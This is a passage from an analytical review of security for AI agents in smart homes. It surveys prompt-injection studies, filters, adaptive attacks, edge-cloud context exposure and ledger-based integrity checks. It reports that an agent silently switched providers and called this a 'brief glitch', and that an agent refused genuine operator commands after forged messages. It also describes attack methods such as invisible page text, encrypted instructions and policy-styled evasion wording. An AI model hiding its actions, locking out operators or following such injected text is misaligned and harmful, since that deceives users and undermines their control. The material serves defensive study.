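The comparison with a lock is uncertain because the researchers timed a light and don't list a lock among their equipment. A monitor would also have to recognise the command as false and send a second one to cancel it. Judging by their measurements, the second command would need at least another 64 milliseconds to reach the broker and take effect. That would leave the monitor about 320 milliseconds to decide, which is enough for a fixed rule but probably not for a cloud model. The second command would also help only if the lock could stop or reverse partway through.

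The study also uses the same 117 milliseconds to argue that a false "unlock" command causes an irreversible action before any person could react. A person would be too slow, but if a lock takes 500 milliseconds to open, it can't have opened in 117. Checking the command before it reaches the lock would remove the need for anyone to react in time.

The broker rarely caused long delays. A slower computer took 64 milliseconds to send a message, and sending the same message to four agents one after another took 55 milliseconds in total. After a simulated disconnection, programs reconnected to the broker in about nine milliseconds.

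Losing the network caused a much longer interruption. When the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to reconnect through a USB cable, including 33.6 seconds to restore the network connection. During the gap, it couldn't receive commands or send records of what it had done, so an attacker who could interrupt the Wi-Fi would gain a period without monitoring.

Such an attacker wouldn't gain half a minute of free control over the house, though, because commands to the lights also went through the broker and the phone couldn't have operated them while disconnected. The gap matters more for anything the phone controls directly, and for an action just before the connection fails, because its record would arrive late. The USB connection was also unusual, since a phone would normally switch to mobile data, which Zhan and colleagues expect to be faster.

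### Sending context to another provider without notice

A cloud fallback automatically switches to a cloud model when the local model fails or runs out of capacity. To test one, Zhan and colleagues sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, which the study says was too much for its local model. The local model returned an error, and the agent software sent the request to Anthropic instead. The user received no notice of the switch, and the agent mentioned only a "brief glitch". The messages passing through the broker looked normal.

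The researchers detected the change by recording network traffic. The phone tried to look up the address of Anthropic's servers ten times during the test, and had not tried before it. These lookups show that the phone contacted the servers but not what it sent, though a cloud model must receive a request to process it.

An attacker might be able to cause this, for example by sending a device enough long messages to fill its context. That could expose private data to a provider the owner hadn't chosen for it. It could also send the request through a router, exposing it to the tampering described above. The experiment tested only the fallback, not an attack that used it.

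However, the study describes the phone's model as local but lists it as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which runs in Google's cloud. It also reports that requests to models travelled over the internet to cloud providers. If so, the context may already have left the home before the fallback, which may only have sent it to a second company. The lack of notice is a problem either way, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when a truly local system fails.

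The same puzzle affects the study's finding of "zero egress", meaning that no data left the home in normal operation. The researchers recorded traffic from the mini PC for ten minutes while it handled 50 messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands, and found nothing going to outside addresses. For comparison, ten requests to OpenAI's interface sent about 65 kilobytes. This compares device messages with model requests, and the researchers acknowledge that the workloads didn't match. The test shows that a home can switch its lights without using the internet, but not that agents relying on Claude, Gemini and GPT kept their context at home.

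### Does architecture matter more than the model's defences?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that how a system is deployed affects its security more than any protection in the model or its prompt. Their experiments can't establish this, because the researchers deliberately excluded prompt injection and didn't measure any model defences. Ranking the two kinds of protection would require testing both against the same attacks, in more than one home.

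The evidence does support the narrower claim that some attacks never reach the model's defences. If a rogue program publishes an "unlock" command directly to the equipment's topic, or a router changes the reply after the model has finished, better model training can't prevent the first harmful action. But signed messages and a direct connection to the provider wouldn't have stopped the calendar invitation that made Gemini open windows, because the assistant issued that command through the normal channel.

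After the study's tests with false messages, the coordinating agent began to treat everything from the broker as suspicious and refused genuine commands from its operator. The researchers had to use Telegram, a separate messaging app, to convince it that the commands were real. An attacker could therefore lock the operator out just by sending obvious forgeries. The broker accepted the false messages because of how the researchers had set it up, but the loss of control came from the model's reaction to them.

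## Does running more of the work on the device reduce the risk?

A hub that runs its own small language model can handle some requests without contacting the cloud. The provider and any intermediary then see less of the household's data, and an attacker on the network has fewer messages to change. But the local model still reads emails, invitations and stored notes. A false note about the side door can lead it to unlock the door without any data leaving the house.

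The amount of private context that leaves the device is therefore separate from the risk that malicious context steers an action, and a design can limit one without limiting the other.

### Four ways to divide a task

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Edge Agents*, compare four ways of dividing a long task between a small "edge model" on the device and a large model in the cloud:

| Division of work | What decides when to use the cloud | What the cloud model sees | Which model chooses the action |
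|---|---|---|---|
| Routing the whole task | A router, once, from the user's request | Everything in the tasks it receives, nothing from the others | The model that received the task |
| Routing each step | A router, before every step | The request and the history so far, at each step it receives | The model that received the step |
| Delegating a step | The edge model | The request and the history so far, at each delegated step | The cloud model for that step, the edge model otherwise |
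| Asking for advice | The edge model | The request and the history so far, each time the edge model asks | Always the edge model |

A router here is a program that chooses between models, unlike the API routers in the previous section, which relay traffic. When it routes each step, it measures how unsure the edge model is about its next token. If the model gives the possible tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is their entropy:

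H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is close to zero when one token is almost certain and grows when many are plausible. When H exceeds a set threshold, the cloud model handles the step.

In this study, every call to the cloud carried the user's request and the agent's history of actions, tool calls and results, with no private information removed. A single call late in a task can therefore reveal most of what the agent has read. Asking the cloud model for advice uploads the same material as handing it a step, though it may sound more cautious.

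When the edge model requests advice from the cloud model, it also sends any malicious text in its history. If that history includes a courier's email with a false claim about the side door, both models process the email. The cloud model might detect the problem and warn the edge model, or it might treat the claim as true and recommend opening the door. The edge model could also fail to act on a good warning.

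### How much private context reached the cloud

Huang and colleagues measured disclosure with EC²-Bench, a set of 128 computer tasks that they published in October 2026. A typical task is to find customers whom nobody has contacted for a month and draft emails to them. In 100 of the tasks, the researchers labelled sensitive details, such as phone numbers, passwords and internal finances. Some of these details were already in the files, and the researchers used a language model to generate other, made-up ones.

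For a task with a set S of sensitive details, the exposure is

E = (1/|S|) · Σ I(s)

where I(s) is 1 if the cloud model saw detail s at any point and 0 if it never did. Because an agent may reword a detail before sending it, a language model judged whether each one had been exposed. Its judgements closely matched those of human annotators on 200 test cases.

The main cloud model was GLM-5.3. These are the results with Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on the device. Completion is an average score for how much of each task the agent got right:

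| Division of work | Completion | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Edge model alone | 39.12% | 0% |
| Routing the whole task | 43.60% | 12.59% |
| Routing each step | 52.71% | 27.52% |
| Delegating a step | 52.88% | 16.45% |
| Asking for advice | 60.46% | 45.46% |
| Cloud model alone | 82.70% | 87.01% |

Delegation completed about as much work as step-by-step routing and exposed far fewer sensitive details. When the cloud model only gave advice and the device chose every action, almost half of users' sensitive details were uploaded, nearly three times as many as with delegation. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its device makes every decision locally and still expose that much of its users' data.

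The average for whole-task routing is low, but individual tasks differ greatly. The average is about a seventh of the cloud-only figure, which is what one would expect if the router kept six in seven tasks on the device and sent the rest to the cloud in full. A user whose medical letter is in one of the tasks sent to the cloud benefits little from the low average.

Better edge models may not reduce exposure either. The researchers used a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to represent future edge models. All four designs completed between 73% and 77% of the tasks, but they exposed between 13% and 79% of the sensitive details. The same model completed 71% of the tasks alone, so asking for advice added less than six percentage points of completion while exposing 79% of the sensitive details.

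These figures don't show which design best resists prompt injection, because the study didn't measure that. Some of the tasks may contain attacks, since 21 concern safety and security and EC²-Bench draws partly on *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which includes injections hidden in documents. But Huang and colleagues report no success rate for such attacks. Comparing the designs would require planting the same malicious text in the same tasks under each one and counting the harmful actions.

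The exposure measure also covers only what the cloud model receives. An agent running entirely on the device would score 0% even if an injected instruction made it email a folder of private files to a stranger.

### Brave's attacks on a cloud agent and a local writing tool

The browser company Brave demonstrated attacks on both kinds of system in 2026. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes tests of Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud service that browses the web for AI agents, and Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the next words as someone types, using a model that runs entirely on the computer.

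The researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a web page on which they had placed instructions in invisible text. The agent opened a form on a site that the researchers controlled and submitted the conversation history through it. It never wrote the summary, and it didn't ask the user for confirmation. Tabstack lets developers add a written restriction on what the agent may do, but doesn't set one by default.

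Malicious text in a document on the computer made Cotypist suggest inaccurate words and the user's login details. The possible damage was smaller because Cotypist can't act by itself, so the user has to press a key to accept a suggestion.

Brave reported the Tabstack attack on 13 May, and by 1 June Mozilla had fixed it and Brave had checked the fix. Cotypist's developers confirmed the problem in their product on 2 June, a day after hearing of it, but Brave doesn't mention a fix.

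Brave has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with Mozilla's browser and the article ends by describing Brave's own AI defences. But both companies confirmed that its account was accurate. The demonstrations are good evidence that injection can work both on the device and in the cloud, but they give no success rates. They also can't show that local software is safer, because the two products differed in what they could do as well as in where the model ran. A local agent with Tabstack's ability to fill in web forms could have leaked the same conversation.

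### Are small local models easier to fool?

Brave argues that local models are at higher risk because they are usually less capable. Tests of the same attacks on small and large models have had more mixed results.

Some results do favour cloud models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by asking them to summarise real web pages in which people had hidden instructions. Small open-weight models followed the instructions in 4.2% of runs, and closed models such as GPT in 0.6%. The closed models also pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the small open-weight models. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show how often they would have taken a harmful action.

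The gap was wider in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested attacks that planted instructions in documents used for compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, compared with 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5.

But a cloud model isn't always harder to fool. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cloud model, had the highest attack success rate, at 41.9%. GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, compared with 22.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 often treated the malicious instruction as part of the job, and it still completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, so the user might not notice the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had much lower rates, at 8.4% each.

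The software around the model also mattered. When the researchers repeated successful attacks with the same models inside Claude Code or Codex, only 22% worked again.

Among open-weight models, larger ones can be easier to attack. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran 929 attacks on each of 15 models using AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks mentioned earlier. These are some of their results without any defence:

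| Model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.6% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 38.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.6% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 84.4% |

Qwen3-1.7B's low rate is poor evidence of safety because, as with the spoken commands described earlier, a low rate can reflect weak ability. But a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to attack. Qwen3.5-9B, another edge model in EC²-Bench, completed more tasks than Qwen3.5-4B and followed fewer injections.

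Results from a simulated robot also varied by model. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) found that a Gemma model with about four billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion followed all three test injections every time, while two models with seven or eight billion did not follow one of the three. Because each model received the same three texts 100 times, with settings that make its answers nearly identical from run to run, the results are closer to three observations per model than 300.

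The best-defended cloud models seem to have an advantage, which probably comes from training against attacks more than from size. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses in its models and make them more robust. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. In a separate set of browser attacks, the success rate was 3.7% against the model alone and zero with the protections in Anthropic's own products.

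A developer who connects a home hub to the same model through an API may not get those protections. These figures also understate how well persistent attackers do. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Claude and GPT models resisted attacks better than other model families, but successful attacks on every model continued to add up as people kept trying.

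### What does sending less context achieve?

Context minimisation means giving a model only the information that it needs for the request. Its effect on injection depends on whether the hub withholds the information from the cloud model alone or from every model that can choose an action:

| Change to the hub | Does the provider see less? | Is malicious text less able to steer an action? |
|---|---|---|
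| Use a local model with the same context | Yes | Only if the local model resists better |
| Mask names and account numbers before uploading | Yes | No, because the attacker's sentence is still there |
| Leave the calendar out of requests that don't need it | Yes | Yes, for text in the calendar |

The request "Get the house ready for the night" doesn't require the calendar. If the hub leaves the calendar out, an outsider's invitation can't influence that request, however vulnerable the model is to injection. This doesn't work when a resident asks what is on the calendar, because the hub then has to include the text that might be malicious.

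Removing too much context can make an attack easier. In the device-labelling experiment described earlier, a model recognised a doorbell despite a false label because it had other, accurate clues. If a hub withholds the door sensor's reading to protect privacy, it also removes evidence that could show that a note about the door is false.

### Attacking the choice of model

A system with two models also needs a router to choose between them, which gives an attacker another target. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes how adding certain text to a request can make a router send it to a weaker, less safe model. An earlier study, *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), mainly pushed requests the other way, from the weak model to the strong one. In a hub, that would send the cloud private context that would otherwise have stayed at home.

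In the earlier study, only 1.2% of requests moved from the strong model to the weak one. The attackers were trying to move requests from the weak model to the strong one, so the low figure isn't evidence that a downgrade is difficult.

How much a downgrade matters depends on how often the system uses the cloud. If a router sends a share r of attacked tasks to the cloud, the overall chance that an attack succeeds is

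r · c + (1 − r) · l

where c is the success rate against the cloud model and l the rate against the local one. Suppose for illustration that c is 2% and l is 12%. A hub that sends 15% of its tasks to the cloud has an overall rate of 10.5%, so it gets little benefit from the stronger model, and an attacker who forces every task onto the local model gains little. If the hub normally sends 85% to the cloud, the rate is 3.5%, and the same downgrade more than triples it to 12%.

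Delegation and advice need no separate router because the edge model decides when to ask for help, but that model may already have read the attacker's text. An attacker could inject an instruction not to ask, or to ask constantly so that the model uploads more. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Silent cloud fallback, described in the previous section, can also send context that the device's owner expected to stay local.

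A small model can also weaken a defence that relies on it. In some designs, the agent's own model writes the rules that ordinary code then enforces. Xu and colleagues tested one such design, Progent, in which the model writes a policy listing the tool calls it may make. Across the 15 models, this cut the average attack success rate from 16.7% to 4.9%, but attacks still succeeded on 14 of them. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and task completion without an attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. The models ranged from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, and the more capable ones didn't write reliably better rules. A slightly larger local model may therefore not fix the problem.

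## Can filters catch malicious context before it reaches the model?

A filter, or detector, checks text for signs of prompt injection and blocks or sets aside whatever looks suspicious. It can run on the device, on a nearby server or in the cloud, and its location determines what evidence it can use.

### What the device and the cloud can each inspect

A home hub has information about how each piece of context arrived. It can detect that an invitation came from an outside address, or that a web page contains invisible text. But it has little computing power, so it is limited to small detectors, which are bad at interpreting meaning.

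The cloud has much stronger models than the hub, but the hub may strip out evidence of where the text came from before uploading it. If the hub joins an email and the household notes into one block of text, the provider can read that the side door stays unlocked on Tuesdays but can't tell that a courier's email is the only source.

A provider that runs the model can also examine its internal computation, which a hub can't do with a cloud model because the API returns only the output. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) studies detectors that use this computation and could block a prompt before the model answers or calls a tool.

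The way a hub converts a web page into text can also change how many false alarms a filter raises. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested one detector on three views of web pages. The detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless content in one view and 7.40% in another.

### A detector on nearby servers

Huang, Meng and Jia (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems*, put a detector on servers between the users and the cloud. The detector is a small classifier from the company Protect AI, built on Microsoft's DeBERTa language model. Each server also stores embeddings of harmless and malicious example prompts and compares new prompts with them. If the detector flags a prompt, the server rejects it without contacting the cloud.

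Checking every prompt takes time, so each server chooses which ones to check. The researchers treat this as a Bayesian game, in which ordinary users, malicious users and the servers' owners all act without knowing what the others will do. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It updates μ, its estimate of the probability that a prompt is safe, using earlier detection results and the prompt's similarity to the stored examples. The new estimate is aμ / (aμ + b(1 − μ)), where a and b measure how well the evidence fits a safe prompt and a malicious one.
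2. It decides how many prompts to check, adding one at a time until the extra cost passes a threshold.
3. It picks the prompts that minimise a weighted sum of ordinary users' delay and the computing resources used.

That sum doesn't include the harm from a missed attack, so the server may skip a dangerous prompt because checking it would take too much computing time. This makes more sense for a company trying to limit computing time than for a household protecting a door lock.

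The researchers tested the detector on 462 prompts from three public datasets and compared it with the cloud model's own refusals. The cloud model was Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which is now old:

| Dataset | Attacks the detector caught | Detector's alarms that were correct | Attacks the cloud model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Classification | 84.2% | 98.3% | 62.6% |
| Benign-Malicious | 83.7% | 97.6% | 44.0% |
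| Malicious-Prompts | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |

In a separate test, four of 20 users were malicious. The full system reduced ordinary users' average delay per token by 16.24% compared with no detection, and it was faster than checking every prompt. The delay fell because blocked prompts never reached the cloud model. In a home where attacks are rare, blocking would save little time, and the checks would mostly add delay.

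No attacker in these tests knew the defence or rewrote a prompt to get past it. The malicious prompts also came from the users themselves, so the results are weak evidence of whether the defence would catch a false sentence in an email from someone else.

### When most alarms are false

The detector's alarms look very reliable in the test because about 57% of the prompts were malicious. In a real home, nearly everything it checks would be harmless, so with the same error rates a larger share of its alarms would be false.

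Suppose a hub processes 2,000 context items a day, such as messages, calendar entries and search results, and one is malicious. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of safe items. On an average day, it raises

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms
- 1,999 × 0.01 ≈ 20 false alarms

About 4.5% of the alarms are real (0.95 / (0.95 + 19.99)). If the hub deletes whatever the detector flags, the residents lose about 20 legitimate items a day. If it asks them to review each flagged item, they will probably start approving everything without reading it.

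Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly help, because fewer than 5% of the alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 83%, but that rate is one hundredth of the one in the example. The results from the edge servers imply about six false alarms among 200 harmless prompts, or 3%. At that rate, this home would get about 60 false alarms a day.

### The Cognitive Firewall

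Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, divide the work between the device and the cloud. Their system, developed at eBay, protects agents that browse the web. It has three layers:

1. The Sentinel runs in the user's browser. It blocks a page if any text is nearly transparent or has a font size close to zero. Otherwise, it asks a small local model, Gemini Nano, whether the text is malicious.
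2. The Planner is a cloud model, Llama 3 8B in the prototype. It looks for manipulation, such as false urgency, and then plans the task.
3. The Guard is a policy gate in the browser. It allows requests only to approved sites, and if the user asked only for information, it blocks requests that would change or delete anything.

The Sentinel also removes most of the page's formatting before uploading the text. This cuts the upload by about 60%, but it means the Planner can't check for hidden text that the Sentinel missed.

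The abstract refers to 1,000 adversarial samples, but 322 of them were normal tasks. These are the results for the remaining 678:

| Layers in use | Attacks that got through | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Not given |
| Sentinel | 86.9% | 0.06 ms |
| Sentinel and Planner | 39.2% | 288 ms |
| All three | 0.88% | 517 ms |

The two filters together let through 39.2% of the attacks, and adding the Guard cut this to under 1%. Lan and Kaul didn't test the Guard alone, so it isn't clear how much the filters add to its protection. They also seem to have assumed that every attack would fool an unprotected agent when they put 100% in the top row.

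The Sentinel is mainly meant to catch hidden text, but it stopped only 89 of the roughly 240 attacks that used it, or 37%. It may have missed some because they placed text behind other parts of the page, which the published algorithm doesn't check for. Its reported time of 0.06 milliseconds probably covers only the formatting checks, because a model with three billion parameters can't read a page that quickly. The full system also blocked 1.7% of normal tasks.

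Lan and Kaul tested attackers who knew how the defence worked, and two of 300 attacks succeeded. Splitting the malicious text into single characters always got it past the Sentinel, but the other layers stopped it. Polite business language worked better. The Planner caught only 39% of these attacks, and the Guard stopped another 59%. The two that succeeded led the system to treat the task as one that required changing data, which relaxed the Guard's rules. This was a fairly mild test, because the attackers used three prepared strategies and didn't revise their text after each failure.

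### PromptShield Home

*PromptShield Home*, the study of background speech and television described earlier, is a comparison of possible designs, not a deployed filter. Each system receives a scene and a proposed action, and must carry out the action, block it or ask the user. Zhang and colleagues tested single models and groups of models that voted, took specialist roles or passed disagreements to another model. They compared these with conventional triggers, such as wake words and pose detectors.

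The researchers didn't run the conventional triggers, but worked out that these would have acted in all 17 clips, although 14 called for no action. The group of specialists blocked action in every clip, including the three that called for it. It still had the highest accuracy of any system tested, 82.4%, because blocking was right in the other 14.

Zhang and colleagues suggest sending each decision to whichever kind of system handles it better. They calculate that a perfect choice between the triggers and a vision model would be right in 94.1% of clips, compared with 76.5% for the vision model alone. The 94.1% is not evidence that the approach would work, because a perfect choice requires knowing the answer in advance. By the same method, a system that always acts and one that always blocks would together score 100%.

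The vision model took 4.9 to 8.6 seconds per decision, depending on how many video frames it processed, and needed about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory. It is too slow for many voice commands and too large for a home hub. No scene involved an attacker who knew the defence.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes the attacks that fail and tries again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden answers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

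Four of the 12 defenses were separate detectors. To attack them, a language model proposed new wordings and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Protect AI's detector is the one on the edge servers described above, so its good results on fixed datasets don't show that it would stop a determined attacker.

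Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office messages. One presented the attacker's action as record-keeping required by company policy. A detector strict enough to flag such a message would also flag many genuine ones. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, though they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Someone attacking a home probably wouldn't see the detector's confidence score. However, the study also included a competition in which more than 500 people beat all the defences they faced, despite having limited information about them. An attacker can also download a public detector and practise on it in private.

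*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. It argues that lasting defences use evidence an attacker can't easily change, such as provenance. If so, the hub's information about where text came from may be more useful than a stronger detector in the cloud.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to extract secrets from a model protected in nine ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each answer before the user saw it. That code could search for a known secret, but a hub has no list of false household notes to check against.

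Only some newer tests include adaptive attackers. In *BrowseSafe++*, one model examines why an attack failed and another rewrites it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), published a month earlier, uses fixed attacks and gives the attacker no feedback, so a good score on it is evidence of protection only against familiar attacks.

### Encrypted instructions

Encryption can also hide an instruction from a filter. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described a way to put instructions in encrypted text and get an assistant to decrypt them with its own code-running tool. According to SecurityWeek, the encrypted text gets through because safeguards classify text without running anything in it. The assistant decrypts the instructions only after they have passed the check.

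Arntz (2026) reports in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that asking xAI's Grok to summarize a web page could expose the user's name, approximate location and conversation history. The method also made Gemini produce content that it normally refuses, but that test isn't evidence that the method could operate a device. Adversa reported the problem to xAI on 3 June and had received no response by publication. By August, the attack succeeded less often against Gemini, but Google hadn't fully fixed the weakness.

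A hub or provider could check text again after a tool decodes it. That would close this gap, but careful wording could get past the second check as easily as the first.

### Training the model to ignore injections

Developers can also train the model to continue the user's task when its input contains an injected instruction. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that such training made Gemini much better at ignoring injections without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks, but added that no model is completely immune.

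Training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard test, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is meant to avoid this weakness by searching for new attacks.

Laboratories published much better results in 2026 than a year earlier, but indirect injection is still harder to stop than direct injection. In OpenAI's August update for its GPT-5.6 models, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, the largest model, while indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against the family's three models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

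The 2.0% attack success rate given earlier for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on Gray Swan's test of 1,130 attacks, was the rate after 15 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol after 15 attempts was 20.0%. A scanner for what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions stopped every browser attack on Opus 5. The browser test covered 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder, so it can't rule out a true success rate of around 2%.

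Stronger attackers get very different results. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study from November, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could test up to 320 versions. In each of 100 scenarios, the goal was to make the model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon:

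| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacking agents never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when they ran on any of three weaker Gemini models. Better models may therefore strengthen attacks as well as defences. Recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition.

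A model that will record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to do something plainly harmful, though unlocking a door may not look harmful either. The researchers also switched off Google's separate filters for these tests. In a smaller test with the filters on, agents using GLM-5.3 broke six of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts.

### Repeated attempts

The earlier formula for a poisoned note that stays in memory, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, if each has a chance p. Results for three Claude models show how far this holds. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6:

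| Model and test | One attempt | After repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The real rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because almost every attempt fails in some scenarios, but they still rise a lot. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The setting also matters, since the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Opus 5 is far more resistant, but an automated attacker can easily make more than 15 attempts.

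An attacker can practise on their own account, like the researchers who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, and send only a version that works. The victim may never see the failed attempts, and their filter has only one chance to catch the attack. An attacker can also send the same text to many people. At a success rate of 0.2%, 100,000 invitations would succeed 200 times on average.

### Old records that were once correct

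Filters have no useful evidence for detecting a rollback attack, in which an attacker replaces current data with an older, genuine version. Suppose that in March the household notes correctly list the side door as unlocked on Tuesdays for the cleaner. The cleaner leaves in June, and the residents delete the line. In July, someone with access to the storage restores the March file.

The restored file contains no commands, hidden text or sentences written by an outsider. The residents wrote it, and every line was true in March. A detector that examines only the content must treat the file the same way in July as it did in March, because the content hasn't changed. To reject the file only when it is out of date, the hub needs evidence that a newer version exists, which the old file can't contain.

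## How can a system prove that stored context is authentic and current?

The hub has to check both integrity and freshness to reject the restored March notes. Integrity means nobody has altered the data without authority, and freshness means the data are the latest valid version. The March notes have integrity because the residents wrote every line, but by July they are no longer fresh.

### From a hash to a ledger

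A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing one word of the file changes the digest, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. If the hub saves a digest of the household notes each evening and recomputes it the next day, it can detect an edit to the line about the side door. But hash functions are public, so an attacker who can write to both the notes and the saved digest can change the notes and replace the digest with a new one that matches.

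A digital signature prevents this. The hub signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder approved exactly that content. Without the private key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the edited notes.

However, an old signature stays valid even after the hub signs a newer file. An attacker who copied the notes and their signature in March can put both back in July, and the check will pass. Adding a version number to the signed file helps only if the hub also remembers which number is the latest. If it keeps that number on the same disk as the notes, the attacker can restore the March number too.

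The hub therefore needs a record that the attacker can't restore together with the notes, such as one on a server outside the home. The server could keep a counter that only goes up, or a ledger, which is a list that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. For the household notes, the protections compare as follows:

| What the attacker does | Digest stored beside the notes | Signature stored beside the notes | Latest digest in a remote ledger |
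|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the line about the side door | Detected only if the attacker leaves the digest alone | Detected | Detected |
| Restores the March notes and everything stored beside them | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gets the assistant to save a false note during normal use | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### How ElephantAgent checks a request

*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that applies the remote ledger to AI agents. The protocol adds a guard and a ledger to an existing agent. The guard runs with the agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The ledger runs in TEEs on several other machines, so it survives if some of them fail.

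The protocol protects a state C = (T, M). T is the set of tools, including their names, descriptions, input formats and permissions. M is the memory, which consists of long-term instructions, the record of past exchanges and the agent's notes. The digest of the state is h = H(C), where H is the hash function. For each request, the system does the following:

1. The guard reads the current tools and memory and computes h.
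2. It sends the ledger a fresh random number, n, as a challenge.
3. The ledger returns the position and digest of its latest entry, with a signature that covers both of them and n.
4. The guard compares the reply with its own position and digest. If anything differs, it stops before the model receives the request.
5. If everything matches, the model plans and the agent runs the tool calls.
6. The guard works out what the next state will be, without yet saving it, and sends the new digest to the ledger as the next entry.
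7. When the ledger returns a signed receipt, the guard saves the changes on the device.

The challenge in step 2 stops an attacker from replaying an old reply from the ledger, since the old reply contains a different n. The guard also keeps the checked state in protected memory, so an attacker can't swap the notes between the check and the planning.

The order of steps 6 and 7 matters if the power fails. Suppose the hub saved a new note first and lost power before recording it in the ledger. After the restart, the guard would reject the genuine note as tampered with because it didn't match the latest ledger entry. In ElephantAgent, the guard first saves an encrypted record of the planned change. After a crash, it compares that record with the ledger. If the ledger has the new entry, the guard finishes the update; otherwise, it discards the change.

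This protects the stored state but can't reverse an action. The agent runs its tool calls in step 5, before the ledger has recorded anything. If the system crashes at that point and the user repeats the request, the agent may perform the same action twice. That is harmless for a door lock but not for a payment, so Jin and colleagues recommend that the tools themselves recognise repeated requests.

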